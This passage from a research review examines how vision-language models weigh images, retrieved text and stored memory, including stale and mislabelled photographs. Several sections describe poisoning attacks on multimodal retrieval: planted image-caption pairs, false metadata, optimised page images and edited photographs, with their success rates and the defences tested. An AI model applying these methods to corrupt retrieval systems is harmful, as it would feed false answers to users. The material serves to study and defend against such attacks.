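| Ministral-3-8B | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.5% | 24.5% |

The gap depends on the kind of fact. For celebrities' birth years, every model nearly always followed the text, whether the prompt named the person or showed a picture.

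Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. When a prompt names the Eiffel Tower, the MLP blocks in the early and middle layers normally add stored facts about it to the vectors for its name, and attention heads in later layers read the answer from those vectors. If text earlier in the prompt contradicts those facts, attention from the name to that text suppresses this recall. The model needs more layers to process a photograph into a form it can match with the words "Eiffel Tower", and by then the MLP blocks have already added "Paris".

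They tested this in three steps on one model from each family, mostly using a margin between the two answers:

$$M = \log P(y_p) - \log P(y_c)$$

Here *y_p* is the remembered answer and *y_c* is the one in the text, so a positive *M* means that memory is winning.

First, they ablated the MLP blocks at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. *M* fell sharply when the subject was a picture but much less when it was a name, as expected if the text had already suppressed recall for named subjects.

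They then masked the attention from the subject's tokens to the contradicting text. For named subjects, *M* moved strongly towards memory. Restoring the MLP outputs from the unmasked run removed most of that shift, so the attention had acted largely through the MLP blocks. For pictured subjects, masking had little effect because there was little suppression to remove.

In the third test, the researchers took the image tokens' vectors from a late layer of a run without the false text and put them into the first layer of a run with it, so that the processed image was available from the start. The models then answered from memory about as often as they did for named subjects. This is the most direct evidence for the timing explanation, although in Ministral, vectors from the latest layers also produced more answers that matched neither memory nor the text.

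In Gemma-3-27B, the exception, the same ablation and masking tests showed suppression for both names and pictures. Size alone can't explain this, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B is larger and still has a gap on some questions.

Asking the models to identify the subject and reason step by step before answering didn't reliably help. The gap widened from 24.1 to 27.3 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 30.0 to 30.6 in Ministral-3-8B. It narrowed from 27.2 to 15.9 in Gemma-3-12B, but almost entirely because the model began answering from memory more often for named subjects.

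Changing the evidence worked better. The models followed the false statement more often when it referred to "the entity pictured" and came with the same photograph as the question. The effect was weaker with a different photograph of the same subject. This limits the method's use in retrieval, because a user's photograph of a town hall will rarely be identical to the one on a retrieved page.

All of this is compatible with the wolf experiment, in which the picture competes with memory, because here the picture triggers the memory that competes with the text.

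### When correct text spoils a correct answer

Even accurate retrieved text can cause errors. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, studied questions that require both a user's picture and outside knowledge. Adding relevant text improved average accuracy but made models fail on some questions they had answered correctly from the picture and their memory alone.

The researchers call the cause attention distraction. With retrieved text in the prompt, the share of attention on the image fell by 12.1–41.1%, depending on the model. The remaining attention also shifted from the relevant part of the image towards the background. Attention weights alone don't prove that this caused the errors, so the effect of correcting the attention is more informative.

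Part of the problem lies in the order of the prompt, which is usually the image (*I*), then the question (*Q*), then the retrieved text (*C*). Because each token can attend only to earlier ones, the question's tokens can't use the retrieved text. The proposed fix, MAD-RAG, asks the question twice:

$$X = [I,\; Q_I,\; C,\; Q_C]$$

The first copy, *Q_I*, comes before the text and can concentrate on the image. The second, *Q_C*, comes after it and can use both. In every layer, MAD-RAG then mixes the attention outputs of the two copies:

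$$\hat{O}(Q_C) = \alpha\, O(Q_I) + (1-\alpha)\, O(Q_C)$$

With *α* at 0.5, each copy contributes half. The method needs no training and adds about 10% to the running time. On three sets of questions it changed accuracy as follows:

| Model | Method | OK-VQA | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary RAG | 65.5% | 53.9% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MAD-RAG | 70.2% | 63.1% | 50.2% |
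| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary RAG | 63.8% | 82.2% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MAD-RAG | 64.9% | 83.3% | 48.4% |

For LLaVA, the method also recovered 74.68% of the spoiled answers on OK-VQA, 70.18% on E-VQA and 44.44% on InfoSeek. These rates overstate the method's benefit, because they count only answers that were already wrong, and any change to the calculation would correct some of those. The gains in overall accuracy are a fairer measure, and they are much smaller for the newer Qwen model than for LLaVA.

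Repeating the question raised LLaVA's accuracy on OK-VQA from 65.46% to 69.65%, and mixing the attention added only another 0.57 points. For Qwen, repeating the question barely changed accuracy, and mixing added about one point. A developer who cannot alter a model's attention can still repeat the question, but the benefit may depend heavily on the model.

Most of these tests used text selected for its relevance. With an ordinary retriever on InfoSeek, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 24.2% with one retrieved passage to 9.9% with five, barely above the 8.0% it scored with none. MAD-RAG's accuracy fell only from 27.3% to 21.2%.

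Shifting attention from the image to the text can also help, depending on the model. ALFAR, an earlier method that does this, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on InfoSeek from 44.0% to 38.7%, but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 45.7% to 48.1%, nearly as much as MAD-RAG did.

### Do models represent reliability at all?

None of these experiments compared a reliable source with an unreliable one, so they could not have found a part of the model that distinguishes the two. Ortu and colleagues sorted attention heads by the word each one favoured. In Paraselli and colleagues' experiment, all the contradicting texts were false, yet they still suppressed the true answer for named subjects.

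Other studies varied the source and found an effect. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of the same neutral articles under the names of eight news outlets and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether each was a credible source. Its answers ranged from a confident yes for the *New York Times* to a confident no for the *National Enquirer*, and its ranking of the outlets largely matched professional ratings. Patching vectors from one outlet's page into another's changed the judgement only from about layer 19 of 28 onward, so the model has an internal signal for an outlet's reputation.

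That signal depends on a name, logo or web address in the image, which anyone can copy and which a plain photograph of a town hall lacks. It outweighed the quality of the article. The model judged an article with anonymous sources and sensational wording credible under a respected outlet's name, and a well-sourced article not credible under a tabloid's. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%. However, Liao and Cao measured credibility judgements and did not test whether the signal affects a model's choice between an image and its memory.

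*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a related weakness in text. Models could often spot impossible statistics when they reviewed a claim on its own, but when the same claim appeared among four conflicting sources, the impossible figures added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Inside two open models, a simple classifier could separate valid from impossible figures when the claim stood alone, but performed close to chance when the models had to combine sources. A signal for whether the source described a proper method was still present when they combined sources.

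Models therefore represent some information about reliability, but no study has shown that the heads and MLP blocks that settle conflicts between images and memory use it. The signals found elsewhere correlate more with reputation and style than with truth. Changing *λ* or *α* shifts the balance for good and bad images alike. Strengthening memory to protect an agent from edited photographs of the town hall will also make it more likely to keep answering "green" after the council has painted the doors red.

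## What happens when a real image is old, mislabelled or shows something else?

Even without an attacker, a genuine photograph can lead the agent to the wrong colour if it was taken before the town hall was repainted or shows a different town hall. Forensic software can't catch either fault, because it looks for traces of editing and these photographs have none.

Better forensic software would have the same limit. Call the photograph *I*, and suppose one website captions it "the town hall in 2006" (*c*₁) while another captions it "the town hall today" (*c*₂). A detector *f* that uses only the pixels has to give both the same score:

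$$f(I, c_1) = f(I, c_2) = f(I)$$

A detector that examines only the pixels gives the same result whether an image's caption is true or false, so it can't be right about both. For this reason, *UNMATCH* (2026), which presents a system for detecting mismatched captions, treats the authenticity of the pixels as a separate problem. A forensic check that finds no editing can even do harm if an agent takes "unedited" to mean "still true".

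### Old images

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how often a model changes an answer it got right from memory after seeing a photograph that used to be accurate. The nearest evidence comes from outdated text and from chest X-rays, and neither is a close match.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly with nothing retrieved and then incorrectly after reading an outdated document. With a neutral prompt, one outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With instructions to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The models followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time.

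The researchers then tested whether dates help. They took 50 of the changes and gave models the same old document with two different "current" dates, one before the official answer changed and one after. The measure was

$$G = R(\text{valid}) - R(\text{outdated})$$

where *R* is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. A model that uses the document only while it applies scores 1, and one that ignores the dates scores 0. Dates alone produced only small gaps. When the prompt also gave the date on which the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on all 50 questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 47 or all 50, depending on the format.

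This fix would be hard to apply to photographs. A medical authority announces when it withdraws a recommendation, but a council may not record when it repainted some doors, and the photographer couldn't have known they would be repainted. Ranking newer documents higher is easier, and it reduced the failures by 4.6–10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking.

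Many photographs have no reliable date. Cameras often store the date in the file as EXIF data, but most images that open-source investigators handle have lost that data, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

A model can instead estimate the date from what the picture shows. Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Time*, asked models for the year of each of 1,028 photographs taken between 1952 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the exact year for 55.6% of them and was off by 1.9 years on average. GPT-5.2 was exactly right for 41.0% and off by 3.6 years on average.

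These pictures were easier to date than a picture of a town hall would be, because they showed World Cups, summits, new phones and the like. The researchers deliberately removed general city views that lacked datable details. The models also relied on colour. When GPT-5.2 had to pick the older of two photographs, it was right 86.3% of the time if the older one was in greyscale, but only 56.8% of the time, which is close to guessing, if the newer one was.

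The X-ray evidence comes from Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*. They built 240 cases around a current chest X-ray and expanded them into 2,522 test items by adding different kinds of context. Ten models had to choose one of 12 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. The researchers took the X-rays that a model read correctly on their own and measured how often the added context made it change to a wrong answer:

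| Added context | Misleading version | Accurate version | Errors that match the misleading finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 13.3% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 28.1% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the examination | 45.6% | 31.3% | 64.2% |
| Arrow drawn on the X-ray | 61.7% | 42.4% | 16.5% |
| Second X-ray | 35.7% | 29.2% | 18.0% |

The first two columns of figures show the share of correct readings that became wrong, and the last column covers only the misleading versions. A misleading second X-ray did less harm than any of the misleading texts, but a misplaced arrow did about as much harm as a false report. Misleading text usually led models to the specific finding it suggested, while misleading images mostly produced scattered errors.

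As in Deng and colleagues' experiments, part of that difference may arise because the text states its claim outright and the image doesn't. These models also read X-rays badly, choosing the right finding in only 8.3–35.8% of cases when given the current X-ray alone.

The misleading second X-ray belongs to a different patient, so it tests a mix-up of records. The test of an old image is in the "accurate" column, where the second X-ray is the same patient's previous one. That image still overturned 29.2% of correct readings. Some of those earlier X-rays may have shown a different condition, because the researchers did not check that each one supported the current finding.

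Even this figure probably overstates the harm. The ten models averaged 23.7% accuracy across all 240 cases with the current X-ray alone and 22.8% with the earlier one added. They must have gained nearly as many correct answers as they lost, which suggests that many of their answers were unstable guesses. The test also sets one supplied image against another, so it doesn't show whether a model would trust an old image over its memory.

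### False labels on true pictures

When a search returns the right photograph with the wrong caption, the model's answer depends on whether it follows the text or the image. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested this kind of conflict on 11 models, using 920 questions about everyday photographs that every model had first answered correctly. Each model then received a message arguing for a wrong answer, for example that a flying bird was sitting. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

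The messages, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, came in four styles: insistent repetition, a logical argument, a claim of expertise and an emotional appeal. The models responded to them very differently:

| Model | Accuracy after repetition | Accuracy after a logical argument | Average over four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 69.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 64.7% |
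| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.3% |

Of the four styles, repetition is the most like a caption, because both make a claim without arguing for it. It was also the style that most affected the two strongest models. But these messages read like a user insisting that the model is wrong ("This is undeniable"), and models may change their answers more readily for a user than for a caption on a retrieved page. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to an agent that reasons before it answers.

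A warning to check the image carefully raised the average accuracy of the four commercial models by 4.4–8.6 points. Lee, Kim and Choi tried a stronger instruction on GPT-5.5, telling it to prefer the X-ray whenever the context disagreed. False notes then overturned 41.1% of its correct readings instead of 76.7%. The instruction may also make the model ignore text that would have corrected it, but *MC-CXR* doesn't include the same test with accurate notes.

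*When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) comes closer to ordinary retrieval. Its benchmark, CMC-Bench, has 3,768 items based on charts and exam questions with pictures. It tests four types of conflict between retrieved text and images: factual, temporal, entity (the wrong person or thing) and granularity (different levels of detail). In some items only the image supports the right answer, in others only the text does, and in the rest neither does.

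The four open models were 17–46 points less accurate when text and image conflicted than when they agreed. Models often favoured one kind of source regardless of which was right, and those that favoured text did especially badly when only the image was correct. These figures combine the four types of conflict, so they can't show whether an outdated image lowers accuracy more than an image of the wrong object.

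The models also failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer in 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave an answer that neither source supported in 51.9%. Of these two failures, only declining to answer would give an agent a reason to search again.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, a model could always find the right answer by looking at the picture. The caption flips in Eletter and colleagues' benchmark can also be checked against the original picture. A false name or date is harder to catch because the picture may not contradict it. If a caption gives the wrong name for a town hall with red doors, and nothing in the picture contradicts that name, even a model that examines the image perfectly will attribute the red doors to the wrong building.

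### Genuine photographs with a false place, date or event

Fact-checkers call a genuine photograph with a false story an out-of-context image. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a study of rumour detection, gives the example of a real flood photograph presented with the wrong place and date. Detecting such an image usually requires outside evidence, such as an earlier publication of the same picture or an independent report of the event. A retrieved report on the same flood isn't enough, because it may not establish where or when the photograph was taken.

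Chatbots have been poor at finding this evidence. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs and asked where, when and by whom each was taken. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter right.

The main problem was that most of the chatbots described the photograph in words and searched for the description, which can fit many pictures. One chatbot mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, because both matched "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen". Grok identified a flood in Valencia as one in Venice because somebody in the picture wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. A reverse image search instead compares the picture itself with stored pictures, and can find exact copies of a published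 photograph.

The chatbots identified places more often than dates. Earlier tests by the investigative group Bellingcat also suggest that some models are good at recognising places. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, ChatGPT o4-mini-high did best, ahead of Google Lens, which beat most of the other models. For the doors, an agent may therefore be more likely to notice that a photograph shows the wrong town than that it is ten years old.

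More recent errors follow the same pattern. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT models about claims it was checking, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT said that a video of a march in September 2025 showed a march in May 2026. Grok and ChatGPT said that footage of a fire in Glasgow was from Tel Aviv.

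Some answers improved after Full Fact published its article, which suggests the models had lacked evidence. Others did not, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong date for the march. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the errors it lists. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. OpenAI said the test did not reflect normal use of ChatGPT, and that supplying links to posts instead of the image files affected the results.

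Models also make the opposite error and reject genuine images. Every chatbot in the Tow Center's test called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and ChatGPT o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 dismissed a Reuters photograph from Gaza on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets. Failing to find a photograph is weak evidence against its authenticity even after a proper reverse image search, and weaker still if the search used only a description of the image.

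Researchers have also built specialised detectors for out-of-context images, but their benchmark scores can be misleading. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali and English benchmark, found that the text alone often revealed the answer, largely because of how its makers had built the false examples. A detector can then score well without comparing the caption with the picture. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* that detectors also tend to do poorly on kinds of news they were not trained on.

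### When the memory is older than the picture

A photograph's age matters only relative to the age of what the model remembers. If the council repainted the doors after the model's training data ended, the answer "green" can be out of date however confident the model is. A photograph taken after the training data ended may deserve more trust than the model's memory, depending on how often such doors change colour.

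Ahmed and colleagues found signs of this ageing in models' medical knowledge. All 12 models they tested scored nearly perfectly on changes in medical advice made years before the models were trained. On recent changes, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, 76% for GPT-4o and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two sets used different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder.

A model's knowledge can't be newer than its training cutoff, but it can be older. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers that were right at the cutoff and have since changed from answers that were already out of date by then. A model trained on data up to 2024 can still name a football coach who left in 2020, perhaps because older pages about that coach outnumber newer ones. A photograph from 2023 could therefore be more current than such a model's knowledge.

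To use this comparison, an agent needs to know when the photograph was taken, but the date on the web page may only show when it was posted. Estimating the date from memory can fail when that memory is out of date. In the Tow Center's test, most chatbots mistook Pope Leo, elected a few months earlier, for one of his predecessors, and so misdated the photograph.

A reverse image search offers a partial check that doesn't depend on the model's memory. A photograph can't be newer than its first appearance online, so if a copy of the town hall picture was on a website in 2006, the picture can't show a repainting in 2026. Finding no early copy proves much less, because the picture may have been in a private album for twenty years before someone put it online.

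## How often do planted and edited images change the answer?

An old or mislabelled photograph usually misleads an agent by accident, but someone who wants the agent to get the colour of the town hall's doors wrong can choose the picture, where to put it and sometimes the text around it. Researchers have tested such attacks by adding false items to their own collections and counting how often a system then answers wrongly. The attacks' success rates range from 0% to 98%, largely because the experiments give attackers control over different things.

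### Two conditions for success

An attack has to pass two steps, which Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, adapt from earlier work on poisoned text. The retriever must return the attacker's image for the target question, and the image must then lead the generator to the attacker's answer. The end-to-end attack success rate is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{attacker's answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

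If the retriever returns the planted photograph for 80% of the targeted questions, and the generator follows it in 70% of those cases, the attack succeeds 56% of the time.

To change an answer, a planted image must be retrieved and then influence the generator, and either step can fail alone. Shereen and colleagues attacked systems that search pictures of document pages. When their attacker had access to the generator but not the retriever, the retriever never returned the planted page, although the page steered the generator well once the researchers put it in the prompt. When the attacker had access to the retriever but not the generator, the retriever ranked the page first in 76% of attempts, but the page had no visible effect on the answers. A study that gives the poisoned image directly to the model measures only the second step.

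### False pictures with false text

Attacks succeed most often when the attacker supplies a picture together with its text. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) added five false image-text pairs per question to the 481,782 pairs in InfoSeek, a collection for answering questions about things in pictures. Two versions of the attack succeeded 90% and 98% of the time on average, in tests with 50 questions per dataset. Rival attacks whose planted items the retriever rarely returned failed to change the final answer.

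MM-PoisonRAG, another attack with image-text pairs, has a targeted form and a global one. The targeted form plants a particular false answer to a particular question, and it succeeded in up to 56% of cases on the MultimodalQA benchmark. The global form is meant only to make the system useless, and one irrelevant item was enough to bring accuracy down to 0%.

Attacks of this kind succeed mostly because of the text that accompanies the image. In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested them on a system that writes its own captions and so never sees the attacker's text, and the success rate was 2.3%. A developer could therefore block much of this threat by discarding the captions that come with images, but this would often lose information that appears nowhere else, such as the name of a building or the date of a photograph.

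### False text on a genuine picture

An attacker may also leave the picture alone and change only its caption, tags or alt text. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, tested this on systems that score each entry by its picture and its text together:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,(e_q \cdot e_{\text{img}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(e_q \cdot e_{\text{text}})$$

Here *e_q*, *e*_img and *e*_text are the vectors for the question, the picture and the accompanying text, and *α* sets how much the picture counts. Unless *α* is 1, better-matching text raises the score of an unchanged picture. The researchers added one false caption per question for 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, a set of questions about images from the web. These are some of the results with LLaVA as the generator:

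| Questions | Retriever | False caption retrieved | Reported success | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | CLIP | 40.4% | 40.1% | 59.6% → 41.3% |
| MultimodalQA | SigLIP | 86.5% | 73.3% | 37.8% → 11.3% |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 94.1% | 54.7% | 39.4% → 6.3% |
| WebQA | SigLIP | 11.4% | 24.2% | 34.0% → 29.5% |

Across all combinations, reported success ranged from 24% to 92%, and SigLIP produced both extremes. It retrieved poorly in this set-up, finding the genuine picture for only about 15% of questions even before the attack.

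The last row also shows that the reported success rate can overcount successful attacks. It is twice the rate at which the retriever returns the false caption, but an attack can't succeed unless that caption is retrieved. Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the model's answer appears in the false caption, even if the model never saw that caption, so perhaps half of the successes in that row are coincidences. The drop in accuracy is a more reliable measure. It ranges from about 4 to 33 percentage points.

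Rewording the questions hardly weakened the attack. Checking whether each caption matched its picture did no better. A false caption could give the wrong colour for the town hall's doors and still be about the town hall, so the false captions were about as similar to the pictures as the true ones.

### One false page in a collection of scans

In the main tests by Shereen and colleagues, the collection held 1,000 page images. Each of the 100 questions had exactly one relevant page, so the planted page competed with that page.

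An attacker with full access to the models got their page ranked first in every attempt against CLIP, a general-purpose retriever, and in 40–80% of attempts against ColPali and GME, two newer retrievers trained on document pages. These percentages come from only five attempts per combination of models, each with a different starting image.

Without access to the target system's models, the attack mostly failed. A page optimised on other models never reached the top five results. Asking an ordinary AI system to write the page worked somewhat better. Pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in 60–100% of attempts but barely changed the answers. GPT-5's pages ranked first in only 20–40% of attempts but changed the answers much more.

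The researchers also tried to build one page that would disrupt every question. With full access, CLIP ranked this page first for at least 90% of test questions, but ColPali and GME never did.

Giving the generator five pages instead of one defeated attacks designed for a single page. When the researchers redesigned the attack for five pages, it worked again with CLIP but not with the other two retrievers. They also had a second model judge whether the answer and the retrieved page were relevant. Two of the three models tested as judges detected nearly every attack. An attack tailored to one judge could fool that judge but did not fool the others, so keeping the choice of judge secret may help.

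### One edited photograph per question

Vis-Poison, the attack by Liang and colleagues, requires much less. The attacker publishes one edited photograph for each question, controls none of the text, and has no access to the retriever, the captioning model, the generator or their prompts.

For each WebQA question, one model chose a false answer and planned a change to a real photograph, and an image editor made the change. On the first attempt, 4,416 of 6,046 edited pictures passed a check that they supported the false answer. The researchers took 1,260 of these, divided equally among nine kinds of edit and between easy and hard questions, and added each to collections of up to 30,000 photographs.

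Because the edit changes only a detail, which automatic captions usually omit, the picture stays a good match for the question, and the retriever often ranked it first:

| How the system searches COCO, a collection of everyday photographs | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 30,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by Llama 4 Scout | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| Captions by GPT-5.4 | 89.1% | 77.9% | 72.0% |
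| Captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.8% |
| Shared embedding, CLIP | 88.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| Shared embedding, Qwen3-VL | 94.6% | 88.6% | 84.1% |

Better captions and newer retrievers helped the attacker, presumably because they make relevant pictures easier to find, including the edited one. The attack was less effective in larger collections. With GPT-5.4's captions, the rate fell by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in size, but Liang and colleagues only tested collections of up to 30,000.

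At that size, the whole attack succeeded on 40.16% to 65.40% of questions, depending on the generator, the retrieval method and the collection. The six generators (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B) differed by only a few points under the same conditions, so most of the spread comes from retrieval.

The product rule predicts the results closely. In the shared-embedding tests on COCO, the retrievers ranked the poisoned picture first for between 66.75% and 84.05% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer 69.5% of the time when it received the picture. Multiplying the retrieval rates by 69.5% gives 46.4% and 58.4%, close to the measured end-to-end rates of 46.35% and 58.97%. A defence that halves the success rate of either step should therefore roughly halve the end-to-end rate.

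### When the model already knows the answer

A poisoned image may succeed because the model did not know the answer, or it may replace a correct answer. Liang and colleagues separate these two cases with three rates. *M*(*q*) is the model's closed-book answer to question *q*, and *M*(*q*, *I*) is its answer when given image *I*. The original image is *I_c*, the poisoned image is *I_p*, the correct answer is *a*, and the attacker's answer is *a*′. The sign ∼ means that two answers mean the same thing.

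$$\text{Poison override rate} = P\big(M(q, I_p) \sim a' \mid M(q) \sim a\big)$$

$$\text{Clean help rate} = P\big(M(q, I_c) \sim a \mid M(q) \not\sim a\big)$$

$$\text{Poison induction rate} = P\big(M(q, I_p) \sim a' \mid M(q) \not\sim a\big)$$

The override rate measures over-reliance, but it counts only cases where the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, not other mistakes. The clean help rate is the share of wrong closed-book answers that a genuine picture corrects. The induction rate is the share of cases in which a model that was already wrong switches to the attacker's answer.

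The researchers called a question easy if two models used for sorting both answered it correctly, and hard if both got it wrong. Averaged over the six generators, the results were:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 78.1% | 20.6% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy with the genuine picture | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| Attacker's answer with the poisoned picture | 63.3% | 76.4% | 69.8% |
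| Poison override rate | 60.6% | 69.1% | 62.4% |

When the models knew the right answer, the poisoned picture still changed it to the attacker's 62.4% of the time. The averages imply a rate of about 77% when the models didn't know the answer (0.493 × 62.4% + 0.507 × 77% ≈ 69.8%, the overall rate). Knowing the answer therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by only about 15 points.

On easy questions, genuine pictures corrected wrong answers more often than poisoned ones produced the attacker's answer, but on hard questions the poisoned pictures had more influence. This may be because an image editor draws the false detail clearly, while the true detail in an ordinary photograph may be small or partly hidden.

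The second row of the table shows that genuine pictures raised accuracy by 34 points. A system that ignored all retrieved images would lose that gain, and whether it would still be more accurate overall depends on the share of images that are poisoned.

Two features of the test probably raised the override rate. First, the generators were instructed to answer "based on the retrieved image", and a similar instruction roughly doubled the errors in Ahmed and colleagues' tests of outdated documents. Second, the generators gave each closed-book answer only once, and many WebQA questions have two possible answers, such as whether an 1849 coin has an odd or even number of stars, so some of the "known" answers must have been lucky guesses. Guessing should matter less on easy questions, and the override rate there was 60.6%, so it can't explain most of the effect.

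### Which edits work

Success depended heavily on what the edit changed. These rates are for poisoned pictures given directly to the generator, averaged over the six models:

| What the edit changes | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|
| Colour | 86.9% |
| One object replaced by another | 83.0% |
| A sign, label or number | 78.6% |
| Surface or texture | 76.3% |
| A person's appearance or pose | 74.0% |
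| Shape or size | 59.2% |
| Scene or background | 58.7% |
| Number of objects | 58.0% |
| Position or arrangement | 53.9% |

The town hall example is close to the worst case, because repainting doors in a picture is a colour edit. Counting and judging positions are harder than naming a colour, so a model may answer correctly only because it missed the false detail. Edits to counts and positions may therefore change the answer less often because models fail to notice them, more than because models rightly doubt the image.

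### The defences that Liang and colleagues tried

The forgery detector TruFor blocked only 3.89% of the edited pictures. It gave them an average score of 0.11, below its default alarm threshold of 0.5. TruFor dates from 2023, before the editing model, so a newer detector might do better.

The text checks worked on captions written by GPT-5.4. One looked for malicious instructions in the caption, and the other compared the caption's claims with the web. Together they blocked 22.78% of Vis-Poison samples, compared with every sample of PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that relies on instructions hidden in text. They missed most Vis-Poison samples because a caption such as "a pub on a street corner in Chester" is true and doesn't mention the downspouts. Liang and colleagues give no matching figures for genuine photographs, so the filters' false-alarm rate is unknown.

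Finally, the researchers gave the generators the top three images instead of only the poisoned one. The average success rate fell from 70.6% to 63.1%, with drops ranging from 3.3 points for Qwen3.5 to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. But the two extra images came from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. A picture of a different street can distract the model from the false photograph without contradicting it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if one of the extra images were a genuine photograph of the same pub.

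### How far the figures carry over

The reported success rates leave out failed edits. About 27% of first attempts did not pass the check, and counting these as failed attacks would lower the end-to-end range to roughly 29–48%. In a separate test with 180 edits, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 73.9% of those that passed and 60.0% of all 180. The published range suits an attacker who can discard failures by choosing among many questions or retrying an edit. The lower figures are more realistic for an attacker who has one attempt at one particular question.

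Gemma 4-31B planned the edits, checked them, and judged whether the generators' answers matched the attacker's. It could have approved a bad edit by mistakenly detecting a false detail in the picture, or counted a failure as a success by matching answers too loosely. Liang and colleagues compared its decisions with people's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for judging answers and 0.73 for checking edits. Using the same model for all three tasks therefore probably didn't inflate the success rates much, though its checks on the edits were less reliable.

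The choice of collection is a more serious limit. COCO and Flickr30k contain general photographs of people, animals and streets, and the paper doesn't mention a genuine picture of the same subject competing with the poisoned one. The edited photograph may therefore have been the only picture of the Bull & Stirrup in the collection. A collection about English pubs, or the web, would contain others. An edited picture and its original have nearly the same retrieval score, so the original might rank first about half the time. That would halve the end-to-end range to about 20–33%. More genuine photographs would lower it further, unless the attacker also planted more copies.

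Ju and colleagues tested an image-only attack on the full InfoSeek collection, so the altered pictures had to compete with genuine items. They changed the pixels of unrelated pictures so that the retriever would rank them highly for a chosen question. The system still captioned these pictures correctly, but they pushed the useful evidence out of the results. With three such pictures per question, the attack succeeded 77.6% of the time on average.

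That figure has a different meaning from Vis-Poison's because it covers only questions that a model got wrong from memory and right with normal retrieval, and any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. Normal retrieval had raised average accuracy from 17.4% to 30.4%, and the attack lowered it by 13.2 points, almost exactly cancelling the gain. The attack did this without planting a particular falsehood or overriding anything the model knew.

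Ju and colleagues also found that genuine evidence protects the answer as long as some of it is still retrieved. In one set-up, where a poisoned picture always reached the top three results, one planted picture succeeded in 22.8% of cases and three succeeded in 95.2%, because three could fill all three places. This protection may be weaker against Vis-Poison, because a convincing photograph of the right pub is harder to ignore than an irrelevant picture.

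Their attacker needs access to the retriever's image encoder. When the researchers tested the pictures on a different retriever, a poisoned picture reached the top three for only 3% of questions. Vis-Poison needs no such access, but it works only when a picture can show the answer. In Ju and colleagues' set of 1,000 questions, 801 asked for facts that are hard to falsify by editing a picture, such as who made an artwork or when a building went up. None of these experiments tests the case that matters most for the town hall, which combines an attacker without encoder access, a chosen false answer and genuine photographs of the same subject.

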